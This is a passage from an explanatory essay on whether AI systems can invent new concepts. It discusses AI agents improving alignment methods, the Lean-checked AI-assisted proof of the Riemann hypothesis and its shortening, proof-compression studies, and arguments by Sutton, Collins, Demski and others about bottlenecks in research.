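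But the human ideas weren't obviously more original. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic idea. The target model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but deny it under pressure, such as when a user insisted on something else. Both methods took the model's answer to the plain question and trained it to give that answer under pressure. The human proposal cites earlier papers that used this kind of training for related problems.

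Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate how novel the methods were, out of 100:

| Behaviour | Human ideas | Agents' best method | Best method when agents had to be novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

The agents could therefore produce more unusual methods when the set-up required it. These methods did at least as well on the scores the agents were trying to improve. In separate simulated conversations, however, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse. A language model's rating is also a crude measure, since an odd mixture of known techniques may get a high score.

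### New concepts or new combinations

Neither study seems to have required a new concept. Even the name of SDPO, the invention that Sol and Fable 5 failed to match, joins two existing terms. "Self-distillation" means training a model on its own output, and "policy optimization" means adjusting how a model acts so that it earns more reward. The successful methods in the study by Chen and colleagues were variations on published ones. If both tasks required combining known ideas, an inability to form new concepts can't explain why the agents succeeded on one and failed on the other. A likelier explanation is that the alignment tasks gave quick, clear feedback. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, so the agents could try many more methods and build on the ones that worked.

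The distinction between a concept and a combination is also less sharp than it sounds. FERMAT's rules build the primes using only the operation of adding one, and Euler's proof about bridges uses only counting and the difference between odd and even. These combinations count as concepts because people went on to use them for other things. The agents, which could read each other's results and extend each other's code, showed a small sign of such reuse. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%, again in a single run of each version. But nobody has checked whether an idea from one of these projects helped with a different kind of problem. That would be much better evidence of a new concept than a novelty rating.

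Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to give them ideas. The agents started from one of the researchers' proposals in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence that agents don't need people to supply the ideas at every stage, at least for problems like these.

People had already supplied other concepts, though, such as "sycophancy". Someone had to notice that chatbots tend to agree with their users, see that this was one problem rather than many mistakes, name it and design tests for it. Chen and colleagues recognise that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test, and they suggest building a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. But someone would first have to see that those examples belong together.

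## What do AI-written proofs show about concepts?

People also chose the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, but a problem doesn't determine the ideas in its proof. The puzzle about Königsberg's bridges didn't mention odd and even numbers, but its solution depends on them. Proofs of famous open problems are a good place to look for new concepts because generations of mathematicians had already tried the obvious uses of the old ones.

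The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui explains in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that Alpöge didn't publish a paper because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, several independent programs had checked it, and the organisations behind Lean and mathlib had certified it as correct.

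The certification relied on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that people had written in Mathlib years earlier. Without such a statement, a program could have checked all 17 million lines, but nobody would have known whether they proved the right statement.

### The estimate at the centre of the proof

Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeros of a certain function, but there is also a version about primes. Take every prime power n up to x (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on) and give it the weight (x/n − 1) log p, where p is the prime that n is a power of. For x = 10, the weights add up to about 9.11. A smooth formula,

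x log x − 1.577x + 1.838,

gives 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between the two stays below 0.05√x from x = 10 onwards. If it were false, the gap would sometimes grow much faster than √x.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind. The estimate is, roughly, that sums like this one can't rise far above √x on certain long stretches of x. If the hypothesis were false, the gap would swing widely in both directions, so an upper limit is enough to rule that out.

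### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a comparatively simple way to do this. His method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution, preferably several times. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6, and its zeros at 1 and 2 each count three times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted this way, so if every solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. Mathematicians check that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

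Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and chose the setting in which something similar might work for whole numbers. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, an established procedure for turning a highly symmetrical function into one with another kind of symmetry. Lifts can be chained by applying each one to the result of the previous one, and each lift helps to repeat a zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

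Alpöge picked this suggestion out of many as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians. It seems less strange when compared with Stepanov's method, in which counting each solution m times leaves an error of roughly m + q/m, ignoring constants, where q is the size of the number system. If q is 10,000, the error is 1,010 for m = 10 or m = 1,000, but 200 for m = 100. For any q, the error is smallest when m is about √q. So once someone treats a lift as a substitute for a repeated zero, √X is a natural length to try, and Alpöge wondered in hindsight what else it could have been. The substitution may be the more original idea, and he says the two of them came to it together.

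This account calls for some care because Alpöge wrote it within days of finishing and paraphrased a summary by Claude for the parts he knew least about. But he clearly says that he couldn't have done the technical work alone, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also got some help from OpenAI's AI, because he had recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in one of the results the company had released.

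*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats press reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The reports also cite the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof therefore depended heavily on existing concepts and on a person who knew which of them to try.

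The long chain of lifts is the best candidate for a new concept, and other people have started to use it. Less than two weeks after the release, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis that refers to "iterated theta lifts" as a construction in its own right. But so far people have mainly used the chains to explain the same proof. Euler's way of counting bridges turned out to be useful for other networks, and it is too early to know whether long chains of lifts will be useful for other problems in number theory.

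### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A good concept can make a proof much shorter. This proof became much shorter on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, one readable and one compact. The community then based its main version on the readable edition.

| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, 20 November | 17,374,215 |
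| Volunteers' tidied version, 25 November | 14,583,569 |
| Community's main version, 26 November | 478,591 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 112,827 |

The compact edition contains about 76,000 lines of code. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checking programs accepted this edition as a proof of exactly the same theorems.

*Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting every item the main theorems don't rely on would have shortened the volunteers' version by only 2.8%, so deletion doesn't account for most of the difference in length. Only 47 of the roughly 26,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems in the community's version match an item in the volunteers' version, and nine of those had to match because they state what the proof must establish. The community's version is shorter because it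 has far fewer items, whose average length is still about 13.6 lines. It also keeps general-purpose material separate from material that only this proof uses.

Better concepts could produce this pattern, but so could a careful second draft, and the original was not written to be short. AI-written Lean is often very long even when the mathematics is old. Fukui reports that in September 2026 Claude used more than 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s.

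Alpöge first said that the written version of his work ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and said the real length was 60,000 pages. The joke was about the written version, not the Lean code, but he added that he had improvised a lot and expected most of it to be unnecessary. The fall from 17 million lines to 76,000 therefore reflects unnecessary material in the first draft at least as much as any new ideas in the second. Takamatsu and colleagues also compared only the text of the items, so they would have missed a lemma that survived in different words.

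### What people can explain so far

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, which it calls the main inequality. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. These hypotheses show which parts of the proof still need an explanation for human readers. They don't cast doubt on the theorem, since Lean has checked a complete proof.

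Holtz's derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an estimate about primes has a similar gap, because it leaves out the arithmetic needed to prove the estimate. Both accounts therefore explain the more familiar parts well but do not cover the part most likely to contain a new concept. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

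Readers of a written explanation may also learn a slightly different argument from the one Lean checked. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, mentions a critique of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For one estimate, the written proof requires four extra derivatives, but the Lean version uses five.

Formalising a proof sometimes helps people see what they haven't understood. Fukui, a psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A referee suggested that he put the argument into Lean with the help of AI agents. This required him to state one step as a separate claim, and he then realised that his manuscript had never proved it. He had relied on the idea without stating it, so nobody could test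 it.

### How well AI-written proofs avoid repetition

The Riemann proof is a single case, and its first draft was unusually careless. Aryal studied AI-written proofs from 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of mathematics and measured how well their authors avoid repeating themselves.

Aryal's program expands each proof, much as Gentzen's procedure does, by replacing every reference to an intermediate claim with a full copy of that claim's proof. It then calculates how much the author's useful claims shorten the expanded version, and how much shorter that version could be if every repeated argument worth naming had a name. Aryal uses "realised compression" for the share of this possible shortening that the author achieves.

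Naming an argument of p steps that occurs u times saves (u − 1)p − (u + 1) steps, because one copy has to stay and the name itself costs a few steps. Suppose an expanded proof has 100 steps, including one 20-step argument that occurs three times and one 10-step argument that occurs twice. Naming the longer argument saves 36 steps and naming the shorter one saves 7, so the best version has 57 steps. An author who names only the longer argument gets down to 64 steps, which is 79% of the possible compression. An author who names only the shorter one gets down to 93, which is 13%. (The percentages compare logarithms of the lengths, so halving a short proof counts as much as halving a long one.)

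| Source of the proofs | Compression realised | Same, for proofs without automation | Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Two human research efforts | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| AI-written proofs on sphere packing | 14% | 33% | 50% |

"Automation" means Lean commands that write part of a proof by themselves. Their output is often very repetitive, and an author can't name its pieces, so proofs without automation give a fairer comparison. The gap is smaller in those proofs but still large.

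Most of the claims that lengthen proofs (last column) are used, but only once. Such a claim adds a step but may make the proof easier to follow, much as a subheading does. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in mathlib are also used only once, but OpenAI's models make many more of them.

The percentages also exaggerate the practical difference. Aryal's averages imply that naming every repeated argument would shorten OpenAI's expanded proofs by about 8% and mathlib's by about 3%. In both libraries, the authors' own claims can save about 2%. OpenAI's models therefore name about as much as mathlib's contributors do, but leave more repeated arguments unnamed. Mathlib is also a demanding standard, since reviewers tidy its proofs before accepting them. Aryal also found no clear difference between OpenAI's library and mathlib in how often they reuse their own lemmas across proofs.

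For a study of concepts, the method's main weakness is that it only recognises identical arguments. Suppose one part of a proof shows that 3² < 5² because 3 < 5, and another shows that 4² < 7² because 4 < 7. A mathematician would prove once that a² < b² whenever 0 < a < b, then use that lemma for both. Aryal's program counts these as two different arguments, so it finds nothing to compress. General lemmas like this can shorten a proof enormously, and nobody has yet measured on this scale how often AI systems miss them. The results support the view that these systems repeat themselves more than people do, but don't show whether they are worse at generalising.

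### Record curves from an older technique

AI systems can also extend human knowledge by pushing an existing method further. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. A solution is rational if its coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, and known rational solutions can be used to find others. For example, the straight line through (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets the curve again at (4, 9). Repeatedly drawing lines and reflecting points across the x-axis leads from those two solutions to every other rational solution. The curve has rank 2 because one starting solution would not be enough.

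In 2024 the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 29. AI-assisted searches between August and November 2026 raised the record to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported that November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks have an upper limit. A longer search can't prove that they don't, however many record curves it finds, so answering the question probably takes a new idea about all elliptic curves.

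### Theorems or concepts

Some mathematicians think that theorems were never their most important product. David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gives an example from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). One of his theorems took only a few pages to prove after some easy preliminaries, which mostly repeated a dozen older papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly this kind should exist and finding a framework in which he could state it simply. He considers two of his definitions the real innovation. One of them later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which did much more for his reputation than the definitions did, because in his profession "definitions are worth zero points".

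Bessis acknowledges that research isn't always like this, and the Riemann hypothesis is nearly the opposite case. Mathematicians had known exactly what to prove since 1859, and all the difficulty lay in proving it. An AI system that is good at such problems may be much worse at noticing that a theorem ought to exist. Famous open problems can't test that ability, because someone has already stated them.

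In a summer 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao called for mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and checking proofs. He thinks the most valuable part is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Sernau's version is a second, far shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But according to its documentation, no mathematician has read it through, so most of the explaining and checking remains to be done.

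In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue that people will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which ones matter. They accept that AI may eventually do this better too, but they argue that mathematics is for human understanding as well as truth. That is a reason to keep mathematicians, but it doesn't give us reason to doubt that machines will become better than people at finding concepts.

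De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so they don't accept 17 million lines of Lean as a proof. In effect they propose a narrower concept of proof, and as with "bachelor", the best definition depends on its purpose. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on Lean, but using the ideas on another problem requires understanding them first. Many mathematicians seem to want that understanding. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof ten days after the certification.

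## Is finding concepts a bottleneck, and for what?

If computers checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, mathematicians might still need years to understand it, so mathematics as a whole would speed up less than proving does. Finding good concepts could slow research in the same way, and the effect would depend on how much of the work consists of finding them.

Engineers calculate such limits with a formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If finding concepts takes up a share s of the work, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

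1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them spent on finding concepts. Making the rest 100 times faster cuts the other 90 days to 0.9. The project then takes 10.9 days, so it is about 9 times faster.

| Share spent on finding concepts | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
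| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

Finding concepts takes up 92% of the 10.9-day project. Doubling the speed of that step would raise the total speed-up from 9 times to 17 times, while making everything else another ten times faster would raise it only to 9.9 times.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the share in any field. The formula also treats the steps as separate, but someone who calculates faster can try out more concepts.

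People who disagree about the future of AI often disagree about how much of the work is finding ideas. Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski expects that once AI does the laborious part of AI research, people will have more time for creative thinking, and new methods will arrive faster. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would more than double the speed of progress towards AI with general intelligence, because ten times as much spare time doesn't produce ten times as many deep ideas. If he is right that speed can at most double, then by Amdahl's formula finding ideas is at least half the work. He bases his view on the history of ideas, but slow progress in the past may partly reflect how few people were looking for them.

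### Einstein's leap

Zahavy's argument about general relativity suggests what a large share might look like. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity. Similarly, if a closed lift accelerates through empty space, objects dropped inside it hit the floor together, as they would on Earth. Einstein worked until 1912 on what follows from treating gravity and acceleration as equivalent, then looked for the right equations with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Within months they had candidate equations that were close, but they wrongly decided that these didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein didn't complete the correct equations until November 1915.

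Zahavy thinks current AI could do much of this later search. If a machine had done the last three years' work 100 times faster, that work would have taken 11 days and the eight years would have become five, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. The estimate is very rough, partly because Einstein spent much of the time before 1912 on quantum theory.

One reply to Zahavy is that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, by bringing inertia and gravity under one law. Zahavy answers that the theory became simple only at the end. Curved space at first made physics more complicated, so a program that preferred short descriptions would probably have kept Newton's law and added an undiscovered planet. Similarly, the notch in the castle wall slowed the search until there were walls to build from it. This is a serious problem for programs that keep only what helps immediately. But a program could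 develop several unpromising ideas for a while before choosing between them, as research groups do.

Zahavy divides the leap into imagining a situation and explaining it. He says that ARC's grid puzzles already test something like the explaining step, and language models now do well on them. For the imagining step, he wants AI systems to have a simulated world in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable, though he limits this proposal to the physical sciences. Such a world may not be enough, because a simulator that follows Newton's laws would show objects falling together in both lifts without indicating that the two situations are the same.

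### Language and communities

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that the obstacle to inventing new language is social rather than a matter of imagination. He points out that nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and that no single speaker controls how it develops. On his account, scientists learn a specialist language by spending time with the people who use it, and new language arises in those groups.

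Collins accepts that computers can discover things people never could when the rules are fixed or someone has supplied clean data. He counts predicting the shapes of proteins as one of these cases, because biologists already agree on what the objects are and how they interact. But he thinks that deciding what to look for, and what counts as a result, takes a kind of intelligence that exists in groups of people.

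The history of the concept of energy gives him some support, since nearly all of its pioneers had contact with others or knew of their work. But a community can be as small as two people. Pairs of strangers sorting picture cards settled on their own names for the fish in a single conversation. Language models already talk with people and with each other, and Alpöge says that he and Claude came to a key idea of the Riemann proof together. Collins asks whether a machine could imitate human intelligence well enough to pass as a member of society and answers "not yet", which does not rule out a future machine that could.

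Scientific communities can also delay new concepts. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal produce a pattern with five-fold symmetry, which was impossible for a periodic crystal under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile for years, until they accepted a new concept, the quasicrystal, whose atoms are ordered but don't repeat at regular intervals. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a model trained on the literature would have dismissed Shechtman's result. That is plausible, but many experts also dismissed the result.

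Bisht and colleagues also make a more practical version of Collins's point. Chemists know which published recipes don't work as written and which materials several groups have given up on, but they rarely publish this, so a model that learns only from papers misses it. Laboratories could partly fix this by recording more. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a program trained on unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

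### Reaching an idea or copying it

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a learner works out for itself, even if someone else had them first, from ideas it copies. He thinks children mostly work ideas out for themselves. For example, they learn what chairs are largely on their own and then attach the word "chair". He thinks language models mostly copy ideas. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he describes their concepts as fixed and partial, and says a model can combine them in new ways but can't rework them to fit a new situation as people do.

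He also explains why copying might not teach a model to reach ideas by itself. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small judgements about what to drop. Only a few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have written much about how they think. Training a model on the published results therefore leaves out the steps between one idea and the next.

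The example of chairs probably makes people look more independent than they are. Children learn to recite number words long before they know what the words mean, and hardly anyone would come up with the concept of zero or absolute temperature alone. People copy most of their difficult concepts and still do a lot with them. It is also hard to tell which ideas a model has copied. Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they can't verify that a result is new.

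Demski agreed in 2025 that language models were poor at novel tasks, but he expected this to change because training methods keep changing. A model that only imitates text can do no better than what people write. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because the model can learn whatever reasoning works, including reasoning nobody has written down. This third method partly addresses the point about missing steps, since the model makes false starts of its own. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified expecting the trend to continue.

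Later events have supported Demski's view on proofs. In 2025 he found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually made a basic error, such as assuming what it was supposed to prove. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later.

Demski also argued that the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know, would far exceed what any expert can do. Adding whatever one can infer from patterns in that knowledge would take a model further still. This is true, but some conclusions in the closure are out of reach until someone finds the right definition. For example, the conclusion of Boolos's curious inference follows from its premises, but the only proof short enough to write down needs the concept of an inductive set.

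There is some evidence that AI systems now find such definitions. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT considers this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan was one of the researchers who found that the orbit-predicting network hadn't learned Newton's force. He says the system introduced small new abstractions while working on the problem, which is the step Asvin G. thought language models lacked. He says it also combined ideas already in the literature. This is one expert's judgement, but it counts against the claim that present systems can't form concepts at all.

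### Abstractions from experience

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trying to earn rewards. He argues that any program is far simpler than the world around it, if only because the world contains other minds as complex as the program. It therefore has to use rough approximations and keep revising them as its situation changes. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed, Sutton says that no one can specify the right abstractions in advance because they depend on the world the program is in. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who develop their own terms for very specific movements and sometimes have no word for them.

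Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps by which it would keep creating abstractions. A baby with a rattle shows roughly how they work:

1. The baby notices a feature of its experience, the sound.
2. It sets itself the task of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option for doing this, which is to grasp the rattle and shake it.
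4. It learns what the option leads to, such as a noise and perhaps a parent who comes to look.
5. It uses this knowledge in plans, for instance when it wants company.

Each new option can lead to further features, and so to more abstract tasks. But researchers have tested little of this at scale. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton admitted that he had no large examples to show. Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose what they learned earlier, and researchers also need better ways to build new features out of old ones. Even with good features, the program would have to choose which ones to build tasks around, and choosing the best set of options is NP-hard in general.

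In the interview, Javed says the ability to form abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. The Erdős result makes that doubtful for mathematics, though Sutton regards mathematics as a special case because the program already knows what each step of a proof does. He says no program has learned a model of its world and then planned with it outside mathematics. That claim is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of games without being told the rules and used those predictions to plan. But MuZero's plans were made up of single moves, and Javed's complaint is that programs don't discover larger units for themselves.

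If Sutton is right, relying on people is part of what limits machine learning. Javed argues that engineers who create artificial training data still have to decide which data are good, so progress can't go beyond their expertise. A program that learned from its own experience wouldn't need them to decide this. Sutton's argument is therefore about present methods, and gives no reason to think that machines will always need people to supply concepts. But someone still has to invent the better method. Benson-Tilsen points out in an earlier essay that Sutton's preference for general methods over built-in knowledge doesn't tell researchers which general methods to use.

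### Getting by with existing concepts

New concepts may also matter less often than this debate suggests. Important ones are rare and spread slowly, and most work consists of applying old ones well. To show how much can still be done with existing concepts, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, gave a language model the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. The extensions stayed within the original articles' goals and assumptions, so they needed no new framework.

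Models might also get new concepts by brute force. They could propose a huge number, test each one, train on those that work and name them afterwards. But The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026) reports Sutton's view that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. In mathematics, though, a program such as Lean can check whether a concept leads to a proof.

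How long a search takes depends heavily on how long each test takes. Suppose one candidate in a million is worth keeping. At a minute per test, 1,000 computers can test a million candidates in about 17 hours, but if each test requires two months of laboratory work, 1,000 laboratories would need about 167 years.

The candidates also have to differ from each other. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models gave similar answers. They suspect that training on people's preferences pushes models towards familiar ideas. This similarity may be easier to fix than the cost of experiments, since the agents that worked on alignment failures produced more unusual methods when they had to.

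### Stated problems, research programmes and new fields

Finding concepts seems least likely to be a bottleneck when someone has already stated the problem and there is a quick way to check answers. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) finds that this holds for history as well as mathematics, and expects models to do best where experts have identified the open problems, the sources are digitized, and a proposed answer can be proved right or wrong. A solution may still need a new concept, as the Königsberg bridges problem did, but a system that can test its attempts quickly has a good chance of finding one.

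Running a research programme also means choosing problems and deciding when to give up on an idea. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery materials, where AI systems can propose materials with almost any property that chemists specify. But chemists first have to decide whether the field most needs a material that conducts better, one that stays stable where it touches other parts of the battery, or one that factories can make cheaply. A system that optimises conductivity adopts one answer to that question without examining it. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models could extend known results in simulated research but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

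In laboratory science, however, experiments may limit progress more than concepts do. Suppose experiments take half of a research programme's time and finding concepts takes a tenth. If AI did all the other work instantly, the programme would be 1.7 times as fast. If AI also found the concepts instantly, the programme would still be only twice as fast. The benefit would be larger if a better concept made many of the experiments unnecessary, as Black's idea that each substance has a characteristic heat did for predicting the temperature of a mixture.

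The arguments of Zahavy and Collins are most convincing when applied to founding a field. Nobody can state the problem in advance, because the terms for stating it don't exist yet, and there may be no early test of whether an idea is good. No AI system has clearly founded a field, though very few people have either.

Finding a new concept is so rare that it takes up almost none of the work in a typical year, but the effect can be large over a century. After 1800, engineers could improve steam engines for decades without a better theory of heat. But physicists could not arrive at the conservation of energy while they believed that heat is never used up, even with better engines and more accurate thermometers.
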